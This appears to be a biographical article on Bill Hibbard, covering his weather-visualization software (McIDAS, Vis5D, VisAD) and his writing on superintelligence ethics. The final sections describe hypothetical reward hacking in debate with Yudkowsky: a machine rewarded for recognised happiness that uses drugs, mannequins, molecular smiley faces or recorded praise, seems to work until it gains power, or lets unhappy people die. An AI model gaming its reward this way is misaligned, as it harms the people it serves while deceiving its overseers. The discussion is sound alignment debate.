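# Bill Hibbard: from scientific visualization at Wisconsin to writing on the ethics of AI

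## Weather graphics at Wisconsin and the making of Vis5D, 1978 to 1998

Bill Hibbard (born 1948) is an American computer scientist and an emeritus senior scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison's Space Science and Engineering Center (SSEC). For most of his working life he wrote software that turns weather data into moving three-dimensional pictures. Weather services in Europe, the United States and China adopted his best-known program, Vis5D. From 2001 he also wrote about superintelligence, a machine mind far more capable than any human's, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of tasks people can. Hibbard told the university's alumni magazine, On Wisconsin, in 2018 that AI had interested him since the mid-1960s, but SSEC hired him to program weather computers. He did not start to study machine intelligence seriously until 2000, four years before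 he retired.

### SSEC, Suomi and McIDAS

Verner Suomi, a pioneer of weather satellites, founded SSEC in 1965. He helped put cameras on NASA's first geostationary satellites, which stay above one spot on the equator and so photograph the same face of the Earth repeatedly. Suomi wanted to take measurements from the pictures. If a cloud moves between one picture and the next, the distance divided by the time gives the wind speed. *The Man computer Interactive Data Access System* (Lazzara, Benson and colleagues, 1999), SSEC's own history of its main software, describes how laborious this was at first. Staff pasted together printouts covering 1,000 square feet or more to show part of a single image, then walked on them in stocking feet looking for a landmark or a cloud. McIDAS, and a prototype before it, put the images on a screen, where the user picked out the clouds and judged the results while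 the computer did the arithmetic. Scientists first used McIDAS operationally on 12 October 1973.

Hibbard came to weather graphics from mathematics. He enrolled at Wisconsin in 1966, earned honourable mentions in the Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, in 1968 and 1969, and took his bachelor's degree in 1970. He started graduate school at Princeton but left before the end of his first semester and returned to Madison for a master's in computer science. Sources differ on the year of that degree. His memoir, *My Career at SSEC* (2006), gives 1974, as does a 1992 conference biography in *William (Bill) L. Hibbard*, a page kept by ACM SIGGRAPH, the main professional society for computer graphics. The magazine *On Wisconsin* gives 1973. The 1974 date probably came from Hibbard in both cases, so the memoir and the biography should not count as two independent sources against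 the magazine.

Hibbard joined SSEC as a McIDAS programmer in March 1978, when the system was moving from one computer to a network of eight Harris minicomputers. Lazzara and colleagues credit him with designing the network, but he takes credit only for the software and credits his colleague Bob Norton with the hardware. He also wrote, for fun, a program that played the board game Othello. It searched ahead through possible moves and used machine learning to adjust the weight it gave to different features of a position. By his account, nobody at SSEC could beat it, and when SSEC counted how often forecasters at a government severe-storms centre used each McIDAS command, the Othello player came first, a result SSEC left out of its report to the agency.

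In December 1980 Hibbard left for Idetik, a company that former SSEC employees had set up to sell systems like McIDAS. It failed after about a year. He then led a smaller firm that made money from devices simulating a weather satellite's signal, but he came to regard leaving SSEC as a mistake. In October 1983 Fred Mosher, a manager at SSEC, asked him back to work on a new NASA-funded project to produce animated three-dimensional weather graphics.

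### From stereo glasses to a picture that turns

The project's software became the 4-D McIDAS, the four dimensions being the three of space plus time. It ran on an IBM mainframe and drew the atmosphere as a box with a map on the bottom and clouds, wind paths and surfaces of equal temperature or moisture inside. At first it used binocular stereo to give the illusion of depth, drawing each scene once for each eye. Viewers wore glasses with one red and one green filter, or later polarized ones.

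The stereo effect was lost on videotape and in print, as Hibbard, Santek and Suomi (1990) note in *Management and Display of Four-Dimensional Environmental Data Sets Using McIDAS*, their final report to NASA. Hibbard had also written in 1986 that meteorologists tended not to believe the depth they saw in 3-D displays, and that the best remedy was to let them move the viewpoint themselves and see the result at once. Moving the viewpoint shows them whether a cloud is in front of the jet stream or behind it.

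The mainframe was too slow for interactive work. Hibbard and Santek reported in their 1989 workshop paper *Interactivity Is the Key* that each image took 10 to 30 seconds to compute and another 30 seconds to load into the display, so an animation could take several hours. The scientists they worked with were usually pleased with the results but then asked for changes. Quicker response was "by far their (and our) primary request".

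There was little evidence that the older displays improved anyone's understanding. In autumn 1987 a meteorology class at Wisconsin drew weather maps of a storm by hand, took a test, studied the same storm in the 4-D graphics and took a similar test. The 17 students did better on some questions and worse on others. All seven who returned a questionnaire said the graphics had helped them grasp the atmosphere in three dimensions. The instructor and her SSEC co-authors called the comparison inconclusive, noting that the group was small and the two tests used different maps.

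Hibbard wanted a machine that could draw shaded 3-D scenes in real time, and he had seen an experimental one at the university in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during a 1986 workshop. Two years later a company called Stellar released the GS 1000, which Hibbard considers the first commercial system that could do this. SSEC received its GS 1000 in late October 1988. After about six weeks of what he calls "feverish programming", Hibbard had the 4-D McIDAS running on it, and in December he showed a video of it at the European Centre for Medium-range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) in Reading, England. He demonstrated the system live at the American Meteorological Society's annual meeting in January 1989.

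The machine redrew the scene within a tenth to a fifth of a second of a command, and producing a videotape took minutes instead of weeks. Hibbard and Santek describe scientists looking through the main variables, seeing what they expected, until something odd turned up. The scientists would add other variables to the scene to find a cause, then look for the cause of that. With several hours between pictures, nobody could follow such a chain of causes very far.

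### The quarrel over Unix and the name

Moving McIDAS to the GS 1000 brought Hibbard into conflict with his managers. This account comes from his memoir, which he wrote sixteen years later with evident resentment.

In spring 1988 SSEC held a series of meetings on the future of McIDAS. IBM mainframes cost more than university researchers could afford, and the DOS operating system was too weak to run a PC version. The McIDAS managers favoured OS/2, IBM's newer system for PCs, and wanted SSEC to keep building its own display hardware. Hibbard argued for buying off-the-shelf workstations and using Unix, which all the coming 3-D machines ran. He says he argued alone and that Suomi's respect for him made him hard to ignore. Over lunch he and the managers agreed on two families of McIDAS, one for each operating system. Suomi retired as director that September.

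Hibbard and his colleague Dave Santek then wrote two papers for the meteorologists' meeting of January 1990, with co-authors from Stellar and the French weather service. One was titled "Unix and X Windows: The Right Choice for Interactive Systems", though SSEC was still promoting OS/2. According to Hibbard, the new director ordered him that month to stop using the name McIDAS for his work. Hibbard renamed it Vis5D and dropped the parts of McIDAS it did not need, while Santek stayed with McIDAS.

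Both papers survive as appendices to the NASA report, and both call the system McIDAS throughout. They understandably annoyed people. They argue that SSEC could no longer afford to build advanced workstations, since Stellar had spent roughly a hundred times as much developing the GS 1000 as SSEC had on its latest model. They also acknowledge that most of the Unix version's code was nearly identical to the OS/2 version's, so Hibbard's case for Unix rested partly on the work of the colleagues he was arguing against.

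SSEC's published history does not mention the order. Lazzara and colleagues, including Santek, write that work on a Unix port began in 1990 because researchers and parts of the federal government were moving to Unix. They do not mention the version that Hibbard and Santek had already described in print, though they thank Hibbard for "innovative solutions to architectural problems". His 1993 SIGGRAPH biography credits him with starting the port. The break may also have been less complete than his phrase "kicked out" suggests, because in 1991 he co-wrote the plan for SSEC's official Unix version.

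He was right on the technical question, as Unix replaced both OS/2 and the mainframe. But Lazzara and colleagues add that the cost of supporting McIDAS then grew disproportionately, because each manufacturer's Unix was different and needed its own testing. According to the 1990 papers, common standards were supposed to make such moves easy.

### How Vis5D works

A weather model divides the air into a grid of points and calculates temperature, pressure, wind and other quantities at every point, one time step after another. Each number in its output has five coordinates: three for position, one for time and one for the variable. The "5D" in Vis5D refers to these coordinates, though the fifth "dimension" is only a list of variables. Hibbard deliberately limited Vis5D to this kind of data because the experiments of the 1980s had shown that simulations are much easier to draw than observations,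 as he explains in a later book chapter, *Vis5D, Cave5D and VisAD*.

The number of values is the product of the five lengths, and it grows quickly. Take a modest grid of 50 × 50 × 20 points, with 30 time steps and 8 variables:

50 × 50 × 20 × 30 × 8 = 12,000,000 values.

These values fill 48 megabytes when stored as ordinary four-byte numbers. Vis5D usually stored each value in one byte, reducing the total to 12 megabytes. The machine must also hold the shapes it draws from the data. Hibbard, Paul and colleagues reported in *Interactive Visualization of Earth and Space Science Computations* (1994) that a grid point and its graphics together take 2.5 bytes. The example therefore needs 30 megabytes, less than the uncompressed numbers alone. The compression mattered on a GS 1000 with 64 megabytes of memory, which could handle about 20 million points.

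A byte can take only 256 values, so compressing the data to bytes lost precision. Vis5D reduced the loss by giving each horizontal layer of each grid its own scale. If temperatures run from −60 to 30 °C over the whole depth of the atmosphere but only from −60 to −40 °C in one high layer, a single scale would record steps of about 0.35 degrees, while a scale fitted to that layer would record steps of about 0.08. Users could also define new variables, for example by typing SPD=SQRT(U\*U+V\*V) to get wind speed from its two horizontal components. For functions that users wrote themselves, Vis5D used the full-precision numbers on disk.

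The program next turns the grids into shapes. A line on a contour map joins places of equal height. In three dimensions the equivalent is a surface, known as an isosurface, through every point where a variable has a chosen value. The surface for a wind speed of 50 metres per second, for example, wraps around the core of the jet stream. Vis5D traces such a surface through the grid and builds it out of small polygons. It can also cut a flat slice through the box, horizontal or vertical, and fill it with colours, contour lines or wind arrows, and the user can drag the slice about with the mouse. For a wind trajectory the user picks a starting point and a time. The program then follows the air from there by solving

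d**x**/dt = **u**(**x**, t),

where **x** is the position of the air and **u** the wind at that place and moment. It works both forwards and backwards in time, and draws the path as a ribbon.

Vis5D computes these shapes once and stores them in a table indexed by time and variable, because they are slow to compute but fast to draw. In 1989 the GS 1000 could compute about two isosurfaces a second on grids of 20,000 points. Each grid in the example above has 50,000 points, so if the work grows in proportion, computing one variable's surfaces for all 30 time steps would take nearly 40 seconds, too slow for animation. With the shapes already stored, Vis5D only has to draw them, and the user can turn the box or switch a variable on or off while the storm keeps moving. Changing the value of an isosurface does require new shapes. Vis5D computes the one for the time step on screen first and adds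 the rest to the animation as they are ready.

If a data set is moderately larger than memory, Vis5D keeps recently used grids in memory and discards the graphics that the user selected longest ago. If the data are many times larger than memory, it computes only the time step on display, and animation becomes very slow.

Hibbard, Paul and colleagues give an example of Vis5D in use. William Gray of Colorado State University had proposed generating electricity from a permanent rainstorm inside a chimney-shaped balloon, seven kilometres high, floating above a tropical ocean. Two Wisconsin researchers simulated the idea to find out whether air would keep rising in the chimney once it had started. Vis5D showed heat as a coloured vertical slice, airflow as yellow streamers and the ice in the cloud as a blue-green isosurface. When something went wrong in the simulation, the researchers could step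 back through time to look for its origin.

### Drawing fog

Surfaces work better for a jet stream than for a cloud, which has no sharp edge. The alternative is volume rendering, which shows a variable as a fog that is thicker where the values are higher. In the late 1980s, exact methods of volume rendering were far too slow for animation. Hibbard and Santek described a faster approximation in their 1989 paper.

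The program finds which of the grid's three axes points most nearly along the line of sight, and treats the grid as a stack of flat sheets at right angles to that axis. Each point on a sheet gets an opacity α between 0 (clear) and 1 (solid), in proportion to the data value there. The program draws the sheets from back to front. The share of background light that gets through the stack is

(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)(1 − α₃) … ,

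and because Hibbard and Santek stored logarithms, the computer could add where it would otherwise have to multiply. A slanting line of sight travels farther between one sheet and the next, so the method adjusts the opacity for the angle. As the user turns the box, another axis comes to lie closest to the line of sight, and the program switches to a different stack.

Hibbard and Santek acknowledged three flaws. Thin, dense layers that slant through the grid show banding, the separate sheets are visible at the edges of the box, and the picture jumps when the stack changes. To fix the jump, they proposed drawing all three stacks every time and averaging them, with the most weight on the stack facing the viewer. This also reduces the other two flaws, but it triples the number of rectangles, from 32,000 to 96,000 for a grid of 40 × 40 × 20 points, and they thought even 32,000 was a little high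 for the machines of the day. Vis5D used the simpler method of switching between stacks.

The technique became common. The 1989 paper describes it in full, and Hibbard says this was the first published description.

### Free code and the people who used it

In his memoir, Hibbard calls Vis5D "undoubtedly the first open source visualization system". In his book chapter, he writes "probably" instead and dates its free release to 1989. The phrase "open source" came into use only in 1998, but people could change and share Vis5D's code well before then. The manual, Vis5d+'s *Overview of Vis5D*, places the program under the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone change the code and pass it on. By 1994, two programmers in Leiden had rewritten Vis5D to run without special graphics software, and SSEC added an improved version of their work to the standard package.

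The date is less certain. The name Vis5D goes back only to 1990, and in November of that year the final report to NASA still listed as future work a general package that would let any scientist load their own data. Some version may well have been free to copy in 1989, but a version meant for outside users seems to have come later. Gnuplot, a program for drawing graphs, had circulated with its source code since 1986, under a licence that allowed people to share their changes only as separate patches. If gnuplot counts as a visualization system, it came first. Vis5D has a good claim to be the first free program for interactive 3-D animation of scientific data, though Hibbard offers no survey of competing programs to support it.

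Free code helped Vis5D spread, as did a change in its structure. Large institutions wanted its graphics inside their own systems, with their own buttons and menus. In 1995 Hibbard and Brian Paul, a young programmer he had hired after Santek left, split the program in two so that other software could call on the part that managed and drew the data. The forecast research laboratory of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration used this to build D3D, a version for the National Weather Service's workstations. According to SSEC's *Vis5D* page, a number of forecast offices used it. ECMWF employed Hibbard for two months in 1998 to fit Vis5D into its workstation software. The US Environmental Protection Agency paid to adapt the program to air-quality models, which track more substances than a weather model does. Hibbard also lists the US Air Force and the Slovak and Chinese weather services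 among the users.

Hibbard and Tripoli (1995) told NASA in *Interactive Access and Management for Four-Dimensional Environmental Data Sets Using McIDAS* that its grant had "fundamentally changed" how meteorologists look at the output of their models. Grant reports tend to make such claims, so the list of institutions that rebuilt their own software around Vis5D is better evidence, although it doesn't show that forecasts improved.

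Hibbard was much less enthusiastic about the virtual-reality version. He and Paul wrote Cave5D for the CAVE, a walk-in display developed at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and showed it at the 1994 SIGGRAPH conference with a new Florida forecast every morning. At a supercomputing conference in San Diego the next year, visitors could click in the CAVE to request and display new data from a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. Hibbard thought the result a "not-very-useful novelty", good for little besides demonstrations. One difficulty was that Vis5D users needed a large panel of buttons, which feels wrong in a virtual room. He gladly handed Cave5D to researchers at Old Dominion University in Virginia, and Argonne later took it over.

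Many scientists had workstations without 3-D graphics hardware. On those machines, Vis5D relied on free but flawed imitations of OpenGL, the standard set of commands for drawing in three dimensions. Paul wrote a better one, called Mesa, on his own while working at SSEC. SSEC described it only as "very similar" to OpenGL and didn't claim that it was a compatible replacement. Mesa became the usual basis for 3-D graphics on Linux and reached far more computers than Vis5D did. Paul's reputation grew with it, and he left for other work.

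SSEC stopped developing Vis5D in the late 1990s. Volunteers continued it as Vis5d+, while Hibbard worked on VisAD, a more general system he had begun in the early 1990s.

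## VisAD, the first writing on superintelligence, and retirement, 1990 to 2004

Vis5D was built for the gridded output of weather models. Readings from ships and aircraft do not fit such a grid, and neither do histograms. At the 1990 SIGGRAPH conference, Hibbard took part in a workshop on data models, which are general schemes for describing what a set of scientific numbers represents. The roughly 25 participants represented almost all the major visualization systems and file formats of the decade. Hibbard says the workshop made him think hard about extending Vis5D's displays to much more general data.

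This became the subject of his doctorate. Larry Landweber, a Wisconsin computer scientist who had known Hibbard as a student in the 1970s, urged him to finish one and introduced him to Charles Dyer, who became his adviser. Hibbard also wanted the degree because it would help him raise money, and because he thought it embarrassed the university that he was leading NASA-funded research without a PhD. He finished in May 1995, aged 47 and older than anyone on his committee.

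The doctorate produced a new system called VisAD (Visualization for Algorithm Development). Hibbard (1995), in *Visualizing Scientific Computations*, complained that existing systems became general by adding special cases. One of them, VISAGE, had over 500 classes of object, and its developers still needed 12,000 lines of extra code for a single application. Other systems let users connect ready-made modules into a network, but in practice support staff built the networks and scientists got a fixed type of picture. Hibbard instead asked what any display of any data has to do, then worked out which displays do it.

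### What a display has to preserve

*A Lattice Model for Data Display*, published by Hibbard, Dyer and Paul in 1994, set out the core of the theory. It treated visualization as a function D that turns each data object u into a display D(u). The obvious requirement, that two different data objects never produce the same display, is too weak. If the data and displays are photographs of the same size, a rule that assigns each photograph another one at random, never using any twice, meets the requirement, but nobody could learn anything from the result.

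They therefore ordered both data and displays by how much information they hold. A temperature somewhere between 18 and 20 °C is less precise than one between 19 and 19.2, which they would write as

[18, 20] ≤ [19, 19.2].

A missing reading, written ⊥, comes below every other value. Adding samples to a set of readings moves the set up the order. Some pairs of objects cannot be compared, but any two objects have a least object that holds the information of both and a greatest object that holds only what they share. Mathematicians call an ordered set with this property a lattice.

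The conditions on D came from Jock Mackinlay, who had studied how to design charts automatically and held that a display should express all the facts in the data and no others. Hibbard and his co-authors took a fact to be a test that more precise data can never overturn. "The temperature is above 15" is undecided for [14, 20] but true for [16, 18], and it stays true if the reading narrows further. Every such test on the data must match a test on the display, and every test on the display must match one on the data. They proved that D meets both conditions exactly when it is a lattice isomorphism. This means that D is one-to-one and keeps the order in both directions:

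u₁ ≤ u₂ if and only if D(u₁) ≤ D(u₂).

For scientific data, the user's choice of how to display the primitive variables, such as time and temperature, determines the whole display. Each continuous variable must map to one continuous feature of the picture, such as a screen axis or a colour scale. No two variables may share a feature, and as a variable increases, its feature must either steadily increase or steadily decrease.

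Take a series of temperature maps. In the notation of the later Java version, the data have the form

time → ((latitude, longitude) → temperature),

so each time has a map, and each point on the map has a temperature. The user then chooses four mappings:

- time → animation
- latitude → vertical axis
- longitude → horizontal axis
- temperature → colour

Suppose one reading is 18 to 20 °C at noon in Madison. It becomes a mark at Madison's position in the noon frame, with a colour from the part of the scale for 18 to 20. If a better thermometer narrows the reading to between 19 and 19.2, the range of colour narrows too. If the thermometer fails, the temperature is undefined and so is the colour. A scale that ran from blue through red and back to blue would break the rules, because the coldest and hottest places would look the same.

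The user can display the same data differently by changing the mappings. If latitude moves to a third axis and time takes the vertical one, the maps form a stack, which makes successive moments easier to compare. Hibbard and colleagues displayed one sequence of satellite images in four ways, including a coloured terrain and a scatter diagram that ignored location.

Hibbard, Dyer and Paul acknowledged that the theory led to no new way of drawing anything. Its main result confirmed what chart designers already did, though the three researchers thought it remarkable that the usual practice followed from such general conditions. Many displays can be correct under these conditions, and people may read some far more easily than others. Mackinlay had criteria for choosing among them, but Hibbard preferred to let scientists try the alternatives on screen and judge for themselves.

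### From C to Java

The first VisAD, which Hibbard wrote in C with help from Brian Paul, ran scientists' programs and displayed their data. It worked like a debugger, which programmers use to halt a program and inspect its variables, but it drew the variables as pictures. It also used its information about the data in calculations. For example, if a scientist subtracted one satellite's image from another's, VisAD first warped one image to line up with the other, then marked the places where they did not overlap as missing.

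Robert Rabin of the National Severe Storms Laboratory was developing a method for finding cumulus clouds in satellite images, and VisAD's display showed a clear correlation between cloud cover and the height of the land. Two astrophysicists at Wisconsin had several million records from an X-ray spectrometer that flew on the Space Shuttle in 1993. Most of the records were spurious, and the astrophysicists needed a program to pick out the real ones. Hibbard had spent a year in the 1980s rewriting the instrument's onboard software.

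One of the five goals in his dissertation was for visualization to take minimal effort from scientists, which the C version did not achieve. Hibbard says VisAD had only a few users, who found it frustrating. In his view, neither the dissertation nor the system was very good, though the work laid the foundation for a better system.

In January 1996 Sun Microsystems released the first full version of Java, a language whose programs can run on different makes of computer and share objects over a network. John Anderson, an associate director of SSEC, suggested rewriting VisAD in it. Java was slow, but Hibbard expected faster hardware to make up for this by the time the new system matured. He had seen other visualization systems fail when they reached the limits of their design, and he wanted one with as few limits as possible. About 18 months later Dave Fulker, director of Unidata, which supplies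 weather data and software to American universities, phoned to ask what Hibbard thought of Java. Unidata's staff then reviewed the design, and Fulker lent Hibbard programmers. Hibbard announced the library on 30 March 1998 in *VisAD Java class library for visualization*.

In the Java version, programmers connect data, displays, calculations and controls such as sliders. Most data objects never change after a program creates them. A separate object, the data reference, points to the current data and can later point to different data, much as X in "X = 3" can later stand for another number. When the data change, every connected display and calculation updates, even on other people's computers.

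In *Java distributed components for numerical visualization in VisAD*, Hibbard, Rueden and colleagues give the example of astronomers adjusting a simulation of the Milky Way until its sky map matches what observers see from Earth. The first astronomer to start the program runs the simulation. Colleagues who join get their own windows and sliders, connected to the same data. They can also change the data by dragging a point in the picture. VisAD can turn a change in the picture into a change in the data because its mappings only describe which variable goes where, and such a description is much easier to apply in reverse than a drawing procedure.

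According to Hibbard, the *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing magazine, accepted that article in 1998, told him three years later that it would appear only online, and printed it in March 2005 after he had appealed to a new president of the ACM.

The Java version was still hard to learn, which Hibbard and his co-authors blamed on its high level of abstraction. They offered beginners a spreadsheet program and a way to load and plot a file with one line of Python, a simpler programming language. But VisAD remained a library for programmers. In *VisAD for Collaborative Visualization of Data Distributed on Clusters*, Hibbard wrote that it could not replace Vis5D until somebody added programs and controls designed for weather models.

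Other groups built programs with VisAD. Unidata made the Integrated Data Viewer (IDV), which combines satellite, radar and model data in one view. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology made forecasting software, and a Wisconsin laboratory made VisBio, a program for examining microscope images.

The IDV also brought Hibbard back to McIDAS, whose name SSEC's director had ordered him to stop using in 1990. Hibbard wrote in 2006 that he had never wanted to leave McIDAS to create his own systems. In about 2002 his colleague Tom Whittaker demonstrated at SSEC that the IDV could do most of what the Unix version, McIDAS-X, did. Hank Revercomb, who was SSEC's director by then, agreed to base the next generation, McIDAS-V, on VisAD and the IDV.

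McIDAS-V is still in use. Avila (2014), in *More Than a Pretty Picture*, reported hundreds of downloads. *McIDAS at 50 Years* (Lazzara, Schaffer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the current generation of McIDAS, free to download, with many active users at NASA's Langley Research Center. It has not replaced McIDAS-X, which Hibbard thought in 2006 was clearly in gradual decline. Twenty years later, the College of DuPage in Illinois still uses McIDAS-X to make satellite images for a weather site that gets about 25 million hits on a weekday. SSEC still offers VisAD's source code, and an undated listing on MVNRepository, a catalogue of Java software, names Tom Rink and Curtis Rueden, whom Hibbard hired in the late 1990s, as VisAD's maintainers.

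### The turn to machine intelligence

In 1999 Hibbard took over VisFiles, a column in SIGGRAPH's quarterly newsletter, *Computer Graphics*. He wrote roughly one piece a year and asked other researchers for the rest. He says a column is a great opportunity to get things off your chest, and he used his to express doubts about virtual reality and, in 2003, to attack the repeated extension of copyright and Microsoft's treatment of Java.

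In February 2001 Hibbard used the column to write about machine intelligence. He had taken a course on AI in 1969, and had believed ever since that machines much more intelligent than people would change human life dramatically. A keynote speech at SIGGRAPH 2000 by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil prompted the column. The speech was so popular that the organisers invited Kurzweil back the next day. *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) summarised a book draft Hibbard had already put online.

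Hibbard notes that injuries, scans and electrical stimulation of the brain all link mental events to physical ones, and concludes that minds have physical explanations and that people will eventually build them. Many biologists think that early humans gained from larger brains because they could keep up relationships in groups of 150 to 200. He reasons that a superintelligent machine could keep up relationships with billions of people at once. Under a rule of thumb known as Metcalfe's law, a network's value grows with the square of its number of users, so ten times the users make it a hundred times as valuable. Hibbard expects this to produce a near-monopoly, with one or a few minds in intimate contact with everybody, so that any flaw in such a machine's values would affect everybody.

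### Why rules fail and what should replace them

The best-known proposal for controlling such machines came from fiction. In 1942 Isaac Asimov gave his robots three laws: do not harm humans or let them come to harm, obey humans unless that breaks the first law, and protect yourself unless that breaks the first two. Hibbard objected that laws are always ambiguous, which is why human societies need judges. He compared such laws to expert systems, AI programs made of hand-written rules, which had failed to produce intelligence. He also worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes" in the laws that governed it.

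Hibbard proposed instead to build values into the way the machine learns. Animals repeat what brings food and avoid what brings pain, and no animal could learn without a built-in sense of good and bad. The equivalent in computing is reinforcement learning. A program, usually called an agent, observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward, then adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward.

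Suppose a household robot can greet its owner with a joke or with the news. It keeps an estimate Q of the reward each greeting brings, and after every attempt it moves the estimate a little towards the result:

new Q = old Q + 0.1 × (reward − old Q).

If Q for the joke starts at 0 and the joke earns a reward of 1, Q rises to 0.1. A second success takes it to 0.19. The robot usually picks the greeting with the higher estimate and occasionally tries the other in case it has improved. Many actions also have delayed effects, so an agent normally estimates the total of its future rewards, counting distant ones for less:

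r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … , with γ between 0 and 1.

The designer has to decide what earns a reward in this procedure, and Hibbard chose human happiness. He called the resulting disposition love, since the machine would want people to be happy and to prosper.

A machine cannot measure happiness directly, so Hibbard proposed two stages. First, fairly simple machines would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then freeze the resulting recogniser and use it to reward more powerful machines, positively when it judged the people they saw and heard to be happy and negatively when it did not. Hibbard also wanted machines to learn to predict future happiness, and to be rewarded according to those predictions and to measures such as health and wealth. The recogniser is the weak point because it learns the outward signs of happiness, and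 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later centred his criticism on this.

Hibbard himself saw another danger, that a machine whose only goal was average happiness could learn to let unhappy people die, or to kill them. If three people's happiness is 9, 8 and 1, the average is 6, and it rises to 8.5 if the unhappy person dies. Hibbard warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number of this kind. His model was the love of a mother, who values each child and puts her energy where it is needed. He offered no formula for this, though. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs one because the agent receives a single number at each step, so somebody must still decide how much one person's misery counts against another's pleasure.

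He also thought it very dangerous to give machines any values in their own interest. He argued that people would understand a superintelligent mind about as well as pets understand people, so they could not predict the effects of a conflict of interests with it. Even a wish for human company was risky, since some people want to be left alone. He suggested rewarding the machine when people want to be with it, so that it would try to attract them but not force itself on them. In return, humans would have to take responsibility for the machines' happiness. Hibbard hoped this would be easy, citing the Dalai Lama's teaching that the path to happiness is compassion and a lack of ego, since he wanted to build machines with roughly these qualities.

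Finally, Hibbard proposed making this design compulsory. In 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had called for a ban on intelligent machines. Hibbard thought voters would never agree to a ban, because the machines could provide wealth without work. He believed they would support a law requiring the machines to love all humans, just as they support safety rules that make cars and household chemicals serve them better. Inspectors can crash-test a car, but Hibbard did not explain how they would test whether a machine loved humans when he expected nobody to understand its mind.

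He wanted the same condition to apply to people who moved their minds into machines. Kurzweil had described swarms of tiny robots that would connect brains to computers and eventually make such a move possible. Hibbard thought this dangerous because people are selfish and the gaps in intelligence between them would grow. The highest human IQ is about twice the average, he wrote, while the largest computer might have 10,000 or 100,000 times the power of an average one. People who kept their human brains would be at the mercy of those who had moved into machines. He doubted that society would forbid the move, since most people would want the longer life it offered, but he hoped society would require anyone who made it to learn to love everyone.

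### The book and retirement

Kluwer Academic/Plenum published the full book, *Super-Intelligent Machines*, in 2002. Hibbard had already made its central proposal in the column. According to On Wisconsin, the book also outlines some of the science behind machine intelligence and discusses how society may adapt, or fail to, as computers boost human brains. Hibbard presented his case against rules at a conference the same year, in a paper that SSEC lists as "Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines". In 2004 he presented another paper, on reinforcement learning as a framework for uniting different kinds of AI research.

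Hibbard retired in July 2004, aged 56. He says that he was having trouble finding grants and, for the first time at SSEC, was charging his hours to the centre's overheads. "If you think that's too young, you should have funded my proposals," he wrote. He also says that the Java version of VisAD was close to the best he could do, and that the younger programmers had the inspiration and energy to improve it, which he lacked. The university's pension was generous and he lived frugally. He did not give AI as a reason for retiring, although he later worked on it full time.

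SSEC's managers asked the university to make him an emeritus, and they let him keep an office and access to its computers. He continued to advise the McIDAS-V project and sat on a review panel for IceCube, a neutrino observatory that the university was developing. The centre also continued to host his writing on AI under the name of the SSEC Machine Intelligence Project. The project's web page describes its method as "my approach", which suggests that he worked on it alone.

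## From critic of the Singularity Institute to MIRI research associate, 2003 to 2015

Hibbard shared the Singularity Institute's fear of superintelligence but thought its plans would fail. The Institute, a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, had published guidelines for building what it called Friendly AI. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Hibbard objected first that the guidelines left out politics. The Institute expected any regulation to be unworkable and trusted that the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to get safety right. Hibbard answered that the companies and governments paying for the largest machines would choose the machines' values, whatever the researchers wanted.

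He also had technical objections. The guidelines had the AI learn its own highest goal, but relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them rigorously. The full definition of friendliness also required the AI to know most people well enough to separate what all human minds share from what is individual. Only a superintelligence could do that, so the AI would need other values until it became one, and the guidelines left those values to the programmers.

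Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would improve the odds of safe AI. Hibbard replied that his case rested on the high probability of unsafe AI without regulation. He later drafted a regulation at the Institute's request.

By 2005 Yudkowsky had a new plan, Collective Volition. A powerful program would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and this would become the superintelligence's goal. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), Hibbard called the plan an improvement and thought it resembled his own, but doubted that the predictions would converge on a single answer. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky ridiculed machines that judged happiness from people's expressions, yet expected his own system to recognise a human scream.

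### The smiley-face dispute

The argument about expressions went back to May 2003. In a message that Hibbard quoted in his reply, Yudkowsky wrote that a machine rewarded for happy faces, voices and body language could satisfy its goal with a euphoric drug or quintillions of tiny mannequins. He wrote that the machine would appear to work until it had the power to do these things.

In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book co-edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He quoted Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a recogniser of human happiness and use it to reward more powerful machines, and asked whether a machine rewarded this way would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky had assumed a poor implementation and attacked an idea that Hibbard had since replaced. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he added that the scenario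 was contradictory, because a machine clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a person.

Yudkowsky replied that a machine does not inspect its code and hand it back if the code does the wrong thing: "The AI *is* the code." He developed the point in "Magical Categories" (2008), using a story he had never managed to trace to a source. In the story, researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. It classifies another 100 photographs perfectly, then fails in the army's own tests. All the tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

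Yudkowsky argued more generally that many rules fit the same examples. Suppose the training pictures show smiling people, marked yes, and frowns, cats and boats, marked no. "A smiling human" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit these pictures, and the two rules disagree only when a molecular smiley face turns up. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels square has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pictures and 2 to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ ways to sort them into yes and no. The examples rule out some of these, and the learner's built-in preferences determine which of the rest it chooses.

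Hibbard answered in June 2006 that people agree almost unanimously on what counts as a human, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify as they do. His 2004 design had already replaced the frozen recogniser with one that kept learning in this way. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem, because such a machine might build tiny speakers that played "Yes! Good job!"

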